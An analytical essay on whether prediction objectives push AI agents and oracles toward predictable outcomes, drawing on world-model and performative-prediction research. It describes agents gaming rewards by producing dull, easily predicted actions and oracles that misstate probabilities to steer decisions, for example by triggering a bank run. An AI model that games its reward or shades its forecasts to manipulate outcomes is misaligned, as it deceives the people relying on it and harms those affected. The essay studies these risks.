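An agent can fall between these cases. If it earns reward for predicting a record that includes its own messages and commands, it can score well by writing dull ones, as these language models did. Rewarding it only for predicting how the environment responds would remove that option. But the agent would still choose its actions, and some actions have more predictable results than others.

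## Does a world model inside an agent make it prefer predictable outcomes?

An agent with a world model can predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. That alone doesn't make it prefer the actions whose results it predicts best, because developers usually use prediction error to train only the model, not how the agent chooses actions.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple example. It trains two networks on recordings of simulated agents doing things like pushing a block or moving a cube with a robot arm. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A predictor takes an embedding and an action and predicts the embedding of the next image. The training used no task reward.

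To use the model, the researchers gave it an image of the current situation and an image of the goal. A search procedure then tried out many action sequences inside the model, whose parameters stayed fixed, and kept the sequence with the lowest cost:

cost = ‖predicted final embedding − goal embedding‖²

The agent carried out the first few actions, looked again and made a new plan.

Prediction error is used to train the model, but not to select actions. The training recordings are also fixed, so the model can't reduce its error by changing what happens in them.

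If anything, this planner slightly favors unpredictable actions, because a predictor trained on squared error learns the average outcome and the planner ignores the spread around it. Suppose the embedding is just a block's position, and the planner minimizes the squared distance between the predicted position and the target. One action leaves the block 1 cm to the left or right of the target with equal chance. The average position is the target itself, so the predicted squared distance is 0. Another action always leaves the block 0.5 cm short, which gives a squared distance of 0.25. The planner chooses the first action, although its true expected squared distance is 1.

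Other systems train a policy inside the model instead of searching when they act. As *RENEW* (2026) explains, developers fit the model to observed transitions, usually by maximum likelihood (which amounts to minimizing surprise), then train the policy on experience the model generates. The policy is still rewarded for performing the task.

### Exploiting the model's errors

The best-known problem with this arrangement is model exploitation. A policy trained inside an imperfect model can learn actions that the model wrongly predicts will earn high reward, and then do badly in the real environment.

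*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in the real environment. It proves that exploitability is nearly unavoidable. If an agent can choose among all small variations of some policy, then any model that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable, leaving aside cases where every policy earns the same. This holds even if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

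Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan without risking a large one. Let δ be the biggest gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones for any single step, and let ε be the size of reversal the developer will tolerate. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step,

safe horizon = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. For δ = 0.0001 it is 101 steps. So a model that is a hundred times more accurate allows planning only about nine times further ahead.

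These errors can favor predictable or unpredictable outcomes. The sales planner from the market example earns 10 on each high-sales day. If it estimates probabilities from simple frequencies, and its records contain one closed day, which happened to have high sales, its model gives high sales a probability of 1 when the market is closed. The planner then closes the market, as a surprise minimizer would. After two closed days without high sales, the estimate falls to 1/3. Closing is now worth 3.3 and opening is worth 5, so the planner reopens the market, whereas a surprise minimizer would have kept it closed.

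### The policy decides what the model learns

An error that leads the agent to avoid an action is harder to correct. Suppose the planner's model is accurate about closed days but has seen only two open days, both with low sales, which happens one time in four. The model predicts no chance of high sales when the market is open, so opening seems to be worth 0 and closing 0.5. The planner then closes the market every day and never collects the data that would correct the model.

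A planner with no reward for accuracy can therefore settle permanently on the predictable option, while its forecasts remain well calibrated for every day it experiences. Nobody could distinguish it from a surprise minimizer by its behavior alone. But if someone corrected its model, it would reopen the market, whereas a surprise minimizer would keep it closed.

Developers have two opposite remedies for gaps in a model's knowledge. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes optimistic methods such as R-Max, which push the agent toward parts of the environment that the model is uncertain about. That would get the market reopened. A pessimistic method called MOReL treats highly uncertain transitions as dead ends, which protects the agent from the model's errors but keeps it in the parts of the environment the model already handles well. This pessimism does create a preference for predictable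 outcomes, and the developer adds it on purpose. If the uncertainty estimate reflects only missing data, though, the agent will avoid unfamiliar outcomes but not random ones it has plenty of data on, such as the toss of a coin it has seen tossed a thousand times.

### Multiplying task reward by accuracy

Some developers of language-model agents have put prediction accuracy into the reward itself. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Agent*, have a single language model choose an action and then predict the next few observations. A prediction's score, from 0 to 1, depends on how much of its text matches what the agent then observes. The reward for the action is

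reward = task reward × (1 + prediction score)

Wang and colleagues multiply the prediction score by task success so that an agent can't earn anything for predicting its own failure. If they added the two, a failed attempt with a prediction score of 0.9 would earn 0.9. Multiplying rules out the outcome in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, where agents in the same household simulation, ALFWorld, ended up predicting almost perfectly while completing almost no tasks.

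Multiplying the task reward by (1 + prediction score) still favors predictable successes. A success with a task reward of 1.0 and a prediction score of 0.9 gets a total of 1.9, while a better but less predictable one, with a task reward of 1.2 and a prediction score of 0.4, gets 1.68. The less predictable success would need a task reward about 36% larger than the predictable one's to match its total.

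In the actual experiments, success earned 1 and failure 0, so the more relevant tradeoff is between chances of success:

| Route | Chance of success | Prediction score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 70% | 0.9 | 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 |
| Reliable | 90% | 0.4 | 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 |

The reward favors the route that fails three times as often, so the agent can end up failing more even though it earns nothing for its predictions on failed attempts.

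The training method can both weaken and strengthen the preference for predictability. It compares whole attempts using task reward alone, compares actions taken from the same state using the combined reward, and adds the results. The first comparison works against the preference. But both use the rescaling that made a tiny prediction reward powerful among failed attempts in the dark-room experiment. If two actions earn 1.80 and 1.82, rescaling turns those rewards into −1 and +1, just as it would if the first action had failed and earned 0. When every attempt at a task succeeds, the comparison of whole attempts adds nothing. The remaining differences come from the prediction score and any discount for slower routes, so rescaling can magnify even a slight difference in predictability.

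When Wang and colleagues removed the prediction reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 90.9% to 88.0% on ALFWorld and from 71.9% to 68.3% in a simulated online shop. Both drops are larger than the usual variation between runs, so the prediction reward seems to have helped. But there was no version that added the rewards instead of multiplying them, so the comparison doesn't test the reason for multiplying. It also doesn't show whether the prediction reward made the agents take more predictable routes.

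Varying how far ahead the agent had to predict gives a better clue. On ALFWorld, where an attempt can last 50 steps, the best setting was two or three steps. When the agent predicted ten steps ahead, success dropped to 75.6%, below the 88.0% it reached with no prediction reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that long predictions crowd out planning and encourage guesswork and reward hacking. The reward formula may also have contributed to the drop. The prediction score is a discounted sum over all predicted steps, so at ten steps it can multiply the task reward by almost 11, compared with at most 3 or 4 in the best setting. Predicting further ahead therefore also gave predictability more weight, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

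During training, the average prediction score rose from about 0.60 to between 0.75 and 0.80. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better prediction, but the agent could also have moved toward actions with more predictable results. Testing the model on the same recorded actions before and after training would distinguish the two explanations, because the agent couldn't choose easier actions.

### Adding accuracy to the score

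Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, add the rewards. Their agent designs molecules. One language model proposes a molecule and predicts its properties, and then a separate program, the evaluator, computes them. The reward at each step is

reward = 0.8 × evaluator's score + 0.2 × prediction accuracy

An unfamiliar molecule with a score of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.50 earns 0.74. A close relative of a known molecule, with a score of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.95, earns about 0.77. The agent therefore has a reason to propose the lower-scoring molecule, because its model predicts that molecule more accurately. Even a useless molecule earns 0.2 if the model correctly predicts that it will be useless.

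The design limits the damage by counting only the best step of each attempt in training, so a long series of dull molecules earns no more than one of them. It also rewards any molecule that scores above 0.25 more than a perfectly predicted failure, no matter how badly the model predicted that molecule's score. Because the evaluator is a fixed function that the agent can't influence, the model could in principle learn to predict it with no uncertainty. Until then, the reward favors familiar molecules, but it never gives the agent a reason to make its surroundings more predictable.

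In the experiments, most of the benefit came from making predictions and very little from being rewarded for them. The table shows the average score of the best molecule found. The agent's target was 4.2.

| Version | Best molecule |
|---|---|
| Agent that makes no predictions | 4.071 |
| Agent that must predict first, with no extra training | 4.329 |
| Agent that must predict first, trained on the combined reward | 4.385 |

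The last step is smaller than the variation between runs, and Li and colleagues didn't train a version with the accuracy weight set to zero, so it isn't clear that the accuracy term helped. There is also no sign that it narrowed the search. The trained agent's molecules were about as diverse as those of the agent that made no predictions, although diversity varied a lot between runs. A developer could apparently keep most of the advantage by asking for a prediction before each action and leaving its accuracy out of the reward.

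### Rewarding predictions about recorded actions

Another method rewards accurate predictions without letting that reward influence the choice of action. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the researchers record every action a language model takes while attempting tasks, along with its result, then split the recordings into separate examples. For each example, the model is given the history and the action, reasons about what will happen, and predicts the next observation. It receives a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to what happened, and 0 otherwise.

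The model being rewarded chose those actions before this training began. During the training, each action is part of the input the model predicts from. A better prediction can't make the action more likely, so the reward doesn't train the model to pick actions with predictable results. The same model later acts, usually after further training on task success.

| Design | Who chooses the action? | Does accuracy count toward that choice? |
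|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | A search procedure | No |
| Reinforcement World Model Learning | The predicting model, before prediction training | No |
| Role-Agent | The predicting model | Yes, when the attempt succeeds |
| WMLLM | The predicting model | Yes, for every molecule |

Prediction training alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. Training on the same data but rewarding only correct formatting resulted in 15.1%, so nearly all of that gain came from learning to predict. Prediction training followed by task training resulted in 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for task training alone.

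The share of the model's actions that were invalid or unproductive, such as "look" and "examine," also fell from 59% to 39%, which counts against a preference for predictable observations. An agent with that preference would have had good reason to keep looking around the same room. In the dark-room experiment, agents that earned reward for accuracy while choosing their actions did favor predictable observations. The two studies differ in too many ways to be a controlled comparison, but we would expect this contrast from the difference in how actions were credited.

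Separating prediction from choice doesn't solve the problem of bad data. About 43% of the 7-billion-parameter model's recorded actions were invalid. The researchers normally discarded most of the examples that were easiest to predict. When they kept them all, the invalid actions dominated training, and success on ALFWorld fell to 2.9%, well below the model's starting rate. With scripted recordings that contained no invalid actions, keeping the easy examples no longer caused a large drop. The original policy produced many easy examples because it was bad at the task, even though it had no incentive to produce them.

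### Training a policy on prediction error

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) removed the task and trained the policy directly on prediction error. The system was a recurrent network with 192 units and fewer than 100,000 parameters. The smallest Role-Agent model is at least 15,000 times larger.

The network moved around a textured two-dimensional grid, where each move shifts the whole view. At first it moved at random and learned to take its own moves into account. When Ye hid the move from the predictor, the prediction error rose to 2.13 times its normal level. Ye then used the prediction error to train the policy as well. The policy soon moved in almost the same direction all the time, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 in its actions. Hiding the move now raised the error to less than 1.6 times normal. Ye's explanation is that the prediction objective favors predictable actions.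 Forcing the policy to be more active lowered the ratio of the two errors further, from 1.52 to 1.39.

Ye reports avoiding this collapse by choosing among several candidate actions at each step instead of training the policy through the prediction error. The figures come from a simpler setting, in which the action shifts one of four wavelike signals. Ye used two predictors, only one of which received the action as input. The system compared four candidates (the policy's own suggestion, two variations on it, and doing nothing) and carried out the one on which the predictors disagreed most. Its actions stayed varied, and access to the action reduced prediction error by 84% on average over five runs. When Ye instead trained the policy by gradient on the same disagreement, it settled on a constant action, and access to that action barely changed prediction error.

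That comparison shows that sampling can avoid a collapse that gradient training produces, but it doesn't show what would happen with a reward for accuracy. Unlike disagreement, which favors actions that matter, accuracy favors actions with predictable results, so an agent that sampled four candidates and always picked the most predictable could still end up repeating itself. Ye also lists purposeful action in two dimensions as a limitation, since all five versions failed at it. The grid experiment therefore directly demonstrates that training a policy for accuracy can make its behavior dull, but only in a very small system and with no established cure. It also can't show whether such a policy would take control of anything, because nothing on the grid moved unless the network did.

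### When a model sets its own targets

A model can make its predictions easy even without a policy. The encoder in *LeWorldModel* produces both the embedding the predictor starts from and the one it has to predict. If training adjusts the encoder only to reduce prediction error, the easiest solution is to give every image the same embedding. This representation collapse makes the next embedding perfectly predictable but the model useless.

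Shrinking the embeddings is enough to lower the error. Suppose an embedding is a single number, c times an object's position, and the predictor is typically wrong about the position by 0.2. The squared error is then

error = c² × 0.04

This is 0.04 at c = 1, 0.0004 at c = 0.1, and 0 at c = 0, although the model has no more information about where the object will be. Language models rewarded for their own confidence could take a similar shortcut, because they also produce what they are scored on.

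The remedies either fix the targets or penalize embeddings that have become too similar.

| Remedy | Why it prevents collapse | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next image itself | The model can't change the image | The model spends capacity on irrelevant detail |
| Use an encoder trained earlier and frozen | The targets stay fixed | The model can represent only what that encoder does |
| Take targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder | Training doesn't adjust the targets directly | Theory explains little about why this works |
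| Penalize embeddings that vary too little or repeat the same information | A constant embedding has no variation | One such method has seven terms to balance |
| Push the embeddings toward a bell-shaped distribution | A constant embedding is far from bell-shaped | The distances between embeddings may mean little |
| Require that the agent's action be recoverable from the embeddings | Identical embeddings carry no trace of the action | Details unrelated to the action may be lost |

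Maes and colleagues use the bell-shaped distribution. Their method projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions, measures how far the values along each direction deviate from a bell curve, and adds a tenth of the average deviation to the prediction error as a penalty. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have no prediction error but a large penalty. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) proposes the last remedy in the table, on the grounds that a useful world model should retain information about the effects of the agent's actions.

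Even when total collapse is prevented, prediction error pushes the encoder to represent whatever is easy to predict. This is the only place in the standard arrangement where training favors predictability, and it affects what the model represents, not what the agent does. It often helps, as with the leaves that Pathak and colleagues wanted their agent to ignore, but it is harmful when the unpredictable part matters. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that most remedies check only overall statistics, such as how widely the embeddings vary, so a model can pass and still lose information about the effects of actions.

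For example, *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested three of these remedies, including the one from *LeWorldModel*. All three prevented collapse, but the resulting models confused tipped cups with upright ones. A planner that chooses actions by how close they bring it to the goal could then knock a cup over and treat the task as complete. It would have no preference for tipped cups and no way to detect the failure.

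## What would an accuracy-maximizing oracle say if its answer changed the outcome?

A prediction can bring about its own outcome even if the predictor has no stake in it. In 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified children who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. They had actually picked about 20% of the children at random, so no preference about whose IQ would rise influenced the selection. Eight months later, as *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* recounts, those children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates'. The proposed explanation is that the teachers treated them differently.

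*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* lists four conditions that together make a prediction self-fulfilling: someone finds it credible, someone acts on it, the situation responds to that action, and the prediction comes true. None of these conditions concerns the predictor's reward.

### A prognosis that confirms itself

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumors respond better to radiotherapy and they are the patients it would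 have helped.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones, and 80 of the first group and 50 of the second live for six months. Without treatment, only 30 of the second group would. Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random survivor a better prognosis than a random patient who died, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 0.66 while the hospital treats everyone. Once the hospital follows the model and stops treating fast-growing tumors, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.75.

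The model looks better because the gap between the two groups has widened. For a simple setting with two kinds of patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment never does harm, reserving it for patients with the better prognosis can't lower the AUC. When the AUC rises, patients are worse off if the hospital previously treated everyone and better off if it previously treated no one. In their simulations, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

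Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, because the model still gives patients with fast-growing tumors a 50% chance of survival but only 30% now survive. But a model that saved lives would also become miscalibrated. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after the hospital adopts it only if any treatments it changed made no difference to survival.

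Retraining removes even this warning, because a model retrained on the new records would give these patients a 30% chance and be calibrated again. Its expected log score on them would improve from −0.693 to −0.611, because their deaths have become easier to predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. A model gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a chance of at least 10%. The patient dies without it. After more such deaths, the retrained model puts the chance at 0%, and the hospital won't find out if ECMO has improved in the meantime.

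Sometimes the patient would have died anyway, and the prediction changes only how they die. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts these cases as self-fulfilling too, because they prevent doctors from learning whether the prognosis was right. A trial that gives the model to some doctors and not others could show its effect on patients, although Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are slow and costly.

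The hospital model would make the same predictions if doctors ignored them. An oracle that chose its answers for their expected score might not.

### An oracle that chooses its answer for the score

The usual theory of scoring rules assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that John McCarthy made this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

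Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption. They write f(p) for the chance of an event once the oracle has announced a probability of p. A prediction is self-consistent if f(p) = p. They use self-consistency as their standard of honesty because a reader can rely on such a prediction when making decisions.

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election if the oracle announces 70%. Each extra point that the oracle announces adds a quarter of a point to the candidate's chance, perhaps because some donors like to back winners. The only self-consistent prediction is then 70%. The expected log score is

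expected score = f(p) ln p + [1 − f(p)] ln(1 − p)

and its slope is

slope = [f(p) − p] / [p(1 − p)] + f′(p) ln[p / (1 − p)]

where f′(p) is the number of points that the chance rises for each extra point announced. These are the two terms from the market example again. The fitting term comes first and pulls the announcement toward the truth. The other is the term for changing the data, which pulls the announcement in whichever direction makes the outcome easier to predict.

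When the oracle announces 70%, the fitting term is zero and the term for changing the data is 0.25 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.21, so it can improve its score by announcing a higher number. The two terms cancel at an announcement of about 77%, which gives the candidate an actual chance of about 72%. The expected score rises only from −0.611 to −0.603, but an oracle that maximizes it will still overstate the candidate's chance by 5 points.

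A self-consistent prediction can be the best one only if the term for changing the data is also zero there. With the log score, this happens only if the predicted probability is exactly 50% or a small change in the prediction would not affect the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. If f is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, the best report has zero probability of being self-consistent, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero. They also show that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem for every f. For any such rule and any prediction that gives every outcome some chance, they construct an f for which that prediction is the only self-consistent one but a different report scores higher.

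### How wrong the best answer can be

"Almost never self-consistent" could still mean wrong by a thousandth of a point, so the size of the error matters. Setting the slope to zero gives the error of the best report:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × p(1 − p) ln[p / (1 − p)]

The scoring-rule factor is zero at 50% and peaks at about 0.224, near 18% and 82%. The other factor, f′(p), is the oracle's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound of this form for other proper scoring rules and for more than two outcomes. Their bound multiplies the oracle's influence by a factor that is larger for rules that reward extreme forecasts more and smaller for rules that penalize misreporting more sharply. For the quadratic score on a yes-or-no question, that factor is at most 0.5.

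| Most that one extra announced point can move the chance | Largest error, log score | Largest error, quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.1 points | 2.2 points | 5 points |
| 0.25 points | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.5 points | 11.2 points | 25 points |

In simulations with two outcomes and a straight-line f, the worst errors were as large as these bounds allow for influence up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the worst error shrank, partly because no announcement can be below 0% or above 100%. With the quadratic score, one of those extremes is often the best report. If each announced percentage point moved the candidate's chance by 0.6 points, an oracle with the quadratic score would do best by announcing 100%, although the actual chance would then be 88%. With the log score, it would announce about 94%, and the actual chance would be about 84%. It would not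 announce 100% because the log score's penalty for being wrong would then be infinite.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score and 1,000 randomly generated influence functions. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the average distance between the best report and the actual probabilities was 0.100, about what an oracle would produce by overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The middle half of the distances lay between 0.042 and 0.138.

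The size of the error correlated somewhat more strongly with how lopsided the self-consistent prediction was (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). These figures come from random functions rather than a real audience, so they show that sizable errors are common in the model but not how large a real oracle's errors would be. A suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions with three or more outcomes.

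### A bank run

A small error doesn't guarantee a small effect on the world. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that announces the probability of a run on a bank, which readers take into account when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent predictions for this function are 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues don't give scores for it, so the figures below are a separate calculation using the log score. As in the market example, the expected score is minus the sum of the remaining uncertainty and a penalty for a mismatched forecast.

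| Announced chance | Actual chance of a run | Remaining uncertainty | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.293 | 0.008 | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.558 | 0.007 | −0.565 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 | 0 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.237 | 0.015 | −0.252 |

The highest-scoring announcement is about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely. It scores better than 5.5%, the best announcement that leaves the bank probably safe. Nothing in the score refers to the bank or its customers. The oracle scores better by causing a panic only because its announcement affects the chance of a run more near 90%, where each extra point announced adds 0.64 points, than near 10%, where each point changes it by 0.4 points.

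The oracle overstates the chance of a run by only about 3.5 points, but its choice of answer determines whether that chance is 9% or 94%. The bound in the previous table limits the overstatement, not how far the answer moves the chance. More than one prediction is self-consistent here because this audience amplifies some predictions. Two different predictions can both be self-consistent only if the actual chance rises, on average, as fast as the announced chance between them. If adding a point to the announced chance never moves the actual chance by a full point, only one prediction is self-consistent. The oracle can still steer the actual chance away from that prediction, and can steer it further as its influence grows. With the log score, influence of at most 0.25 limits the shift to under 2 points, but influence of 0.6 moved the candidate's chance from 70% to about 84%.

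Requiring self-consistent answers wouldn't protect the bank. Announcing 10% or 90% would be equally honest and score equally well, but announcing 90% would probably ruin the bank. If the higher self-consistent prediction were 95% instead, it would score −0.199, which is better than the score for 10%. An oracle limited to self-consistent answers would then announce 95% and probably cause a run.

Choosing an oracle by its track record wouldn't help either. Suppose another oracle ignores its own influence and announces 30%, its estimate of the chance if it said nothing. The actual chance becomes 24.6%, so this oracle is off by 5.4 points. The oracle that causes the run is off by less, so a newspaper that kept whichever oracle had the better score would keep that one.

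### When no answer is right

Announcing a prediction can make it wrong. In a simplified epidemic that Boeken and colleagues describe, policymakers impose social distancing if the announced probability of many cases is above 50%. A wave of cases always comes without distancing and never comes with it. No announcement is self-consistent, because any probability above 50% prevents the wave and any other lets it happen.

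An oracle that maximized its log score would announce exactly 50%. The policymakers would then do nothing and the wave would be certain to come, but the oracle would get its best possible score, −0.693. It would score worse with a lower number, because the wave would still come, and with a higher one, because the policymakers would prevent a wave it had called more likely than not.

The policymakers could instead ask how likely the wave is with distancing and how likely it is without. The correct answers are 0% and 100%, whatever the oracle announces. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional questions have a correct answer whenever the announcement affects the outcome only through the condition, in this case the policy. But a correct answer doesn't necessarily score best.

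### Steering a choice between two actions

They show this with an example adapted from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a shop can advertise on the radio, which works with probability 50%, or on billboards, which work with probability 25%. It asks the oracle about both and picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the oracle gives the correct probabilities, the shop chooses radio, and the expected log score is −0.693. If the oracle says that radio has only a 20% chance, the shop chooses billboards, and the expected score is −0.562. (Boeken and colleagues use the quadratic score, which rises from −0.25 to about −0.19.)

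The false forecast doesn't lower the oracle's score, because the shop never runs the radio campaign and so never tests the forecast. The oracle's forecast for billboards is exactly right. If the shop asked the same questions a thousand times, the oracle's forecasts would be perfectly calibrated for every campaign the shop ran, yet they would steer the shop to the worse campaign each time. In the election and bank examples, by contrast, the oracle had to misstate the probability of the event it was scored on, and a long record could reveal that.

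The better campaign for the shop sometimes also gives the oracle a better score. If radio worked 90% of the time and billboards 50%, honest forecasts would lead the shop to choose radio, on which the oracle would also score better. But if radio worked 80% of the time and billboards 5%, the oracle would score −0.500 for radio and −0.199 for billboards. It would score better with billboards, even though they would almost always fail, because near-certain failure is easier to predict than likely success.

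The oracle may also misstate the chance that the shop's chosen action will work. Suppose billboards are cheaper, so the shop uses them if they have at least a 30% chance of working and uses radio otherwise. The true chance for billboards is 25%, but if the oracle announces 30%, the shop uses them and the oracle's expected score is −0.568. That beats the −0.693 it would get for forecasting the radio campaign perfectly. Boeken and colleagues prove that for any ordinary scoring rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can beat a perfect forecast of a hard one, there is some way of choosing actions that makes a wrong forecast score best.

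### How this compares with surprise minimization

The surprise minimizer, too, closed the market to reduce remaining uncertainty. It forecast sales perfectly whether the market was open or closed, so it had no penalty for misreporting and could improve its score only by acting. The log-score oracle has the same objective, but its only action is its report. When that report is scored, the oracle gives up some accuracy to make the outcome more certain. It incurs no penalty, like the surprise minimizer, when other people act on a forecast that nobody will test, as with the radio campaign.

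Both objectives favor predictable outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are calm. SMiRL's agents often kept their surroundings stable because stable surroundings were the familiar ones available. The newspaper's oracle would predict more accurately if it caused a panic, because in that example a panic is the most predictable outcome it can bring about.

The match is exact only for the log score. With the quadratic score, an honest forecast of an event with probability p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is also smallest near 0% and 100%. But some proper scoring rules give a higher expected score to an honest forecast of 90% than to one of 10%, so an oracle under such a rule would have a reason to make the event happen even if its absence were equally predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if several predictions are self-consistent, a strictly proper rule never gives the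 highest expected score to one that lies between others, so an oracle limited to self-consistent answers would never choose 60% for the bank run.

### What the theorems assume

In the model Oesterheld and colleagues use, the oracle knows f and the person asking doesn't. More precisely, f describes what the oracle believes about its own influence. If the oracle wrongly believed that its announcements influenced elections, it would still announce 77% for the candidate, even though the candidate's chance would stay at 70%. An oracle that knew nothing about its influence could cause a bank run only by accident.

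The oracle also has to find the best report, and in the bank example that takes a wide search. An oracle that started at 10% and adjusted its announcement in small steps would move down to about 5.5% and stop, because any small change from there lowers its score. To discover that 97% scores better, it would have to try very different announcements or predict how readers would react to them. The harm this scoring rule could cause therefore depends partly on how the oracle searches.

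Finally, the theorems assume that the oracle chooses its reports to maximize expected score, taking their effects into account. Training that follows only the fitting term wouldn't produce such an oracle, because that term is zero at both 10% and 90% and so gives no reason to prefer a run.

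## Which kinds of training could teach a predictor to steer?

Training can teach a predictor to steer only if the training depends on the outcomes that the predictions cause. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with an imaginary coin whose bias depends partly on a model's prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts a 50% chance of heads, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the actual chance by 0.2 percentage points. The model's loss is its squared error.

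| Training | Prediction | Actual chance of heads | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on old records | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Repeatedly, on new records | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Selection among models by deployed accuracy | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| Reinforcement learning on live outcomes | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The old records show 70% heads because they were collected when the forecast was always 50%. A model trained once on these records predicts 70%, and announcing that prediction raises the actual chance to 74%. Retraining on the new tosses gives 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%, where the prediction and the chance agree. But the loss is lowest when the model predicts 83%. That prediction is almost 7 points too high, but announcing it pushes the chance further from 50%, which makes the coin easier to predict. In general, suppose the coin's own bias is μ points away from 50%, and each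 point between the announced prediction and 50% moves the chance by ε points. Then training once gives a prediction μ points away from 50%, repeated retraining gives μ/(1 − ε), and minimizing the loss gives μ/(1 − 2ε).

Training on records, whether old or new, compares predictions on tosses that have already happened, so a prediction gets no credit for changing the coin. Selection and reinforcement learning compare the scores that different predictions earned, and those scores include the effect on the coin. The figures for these two methods assume that training finds the best prediction and that each prediction affects only its own tosses, but either assumption can fail.

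### Retraining on a world the model has changed

Developers retrain models whenever the data seem to have shifted, often without knowing why. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the process with a simple rule:

next model = the model with the lowest loss on the data that the current model brought about

Each round of retraining is ordinary supervised learning. Once the coin has settled at 75%, about 75% of the latest recorded flips are heads, so any other prediction would fit the records worse. A developer would have to deploy a model that predicts 83% to discover that this gives a lower loss, and the records give no reason to try it. Retraining therefore tends toward self-consistent predictions without searching for the one with the lowest loss.

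Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single self-consistent model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves upward, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. For the coin, retraining settles as long as raising the announced chance by one point moves the actual chance by less than a point. With an influence of 0.2, each round cuts the remaining error to a fifth, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the process reaches the exact answer only in the limit, so developers stop when the updates become small.

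Under similar conditions, the self-consistent model is also close to the best-scoring one. If each percentage point in the announced prediction moved the coin's probability by only 0.02 points, retraining would lead to a prediction of 70.4%, while the best-scoring prediction would be 70.8%. When a predictor has little influence, it hardly matters which of the two its training finds.

If the influence is too strong or too abrupt, retraining may never settle. In the epidemic example, policymakers prevent a wave of cases whenever the announced probability is above 50%. If the model predicts 100%, no wave comes, so the retrained model predicts 0%. The wave then comes, and the next model predicts 100% again.

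Retraining can also settle on more than one prediction. Suppose the newspaper in the bank-run example covers many similar banks and retrains its system each year on what followed its announcements. A system that starts at 30% moves to 24.6%, 19.5% and 15.5% on its way to 10%. One that starts at 61% climbs slowly to 90%. Neither continues to the nearby announcement that would score better, which is 5.5% for the first and 97% for the second. Treutlein and Hudson point out that the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which self-consistent prediction such a system reaches. Chance variation in the first year's data could therefore determine whether the banks stay safe.

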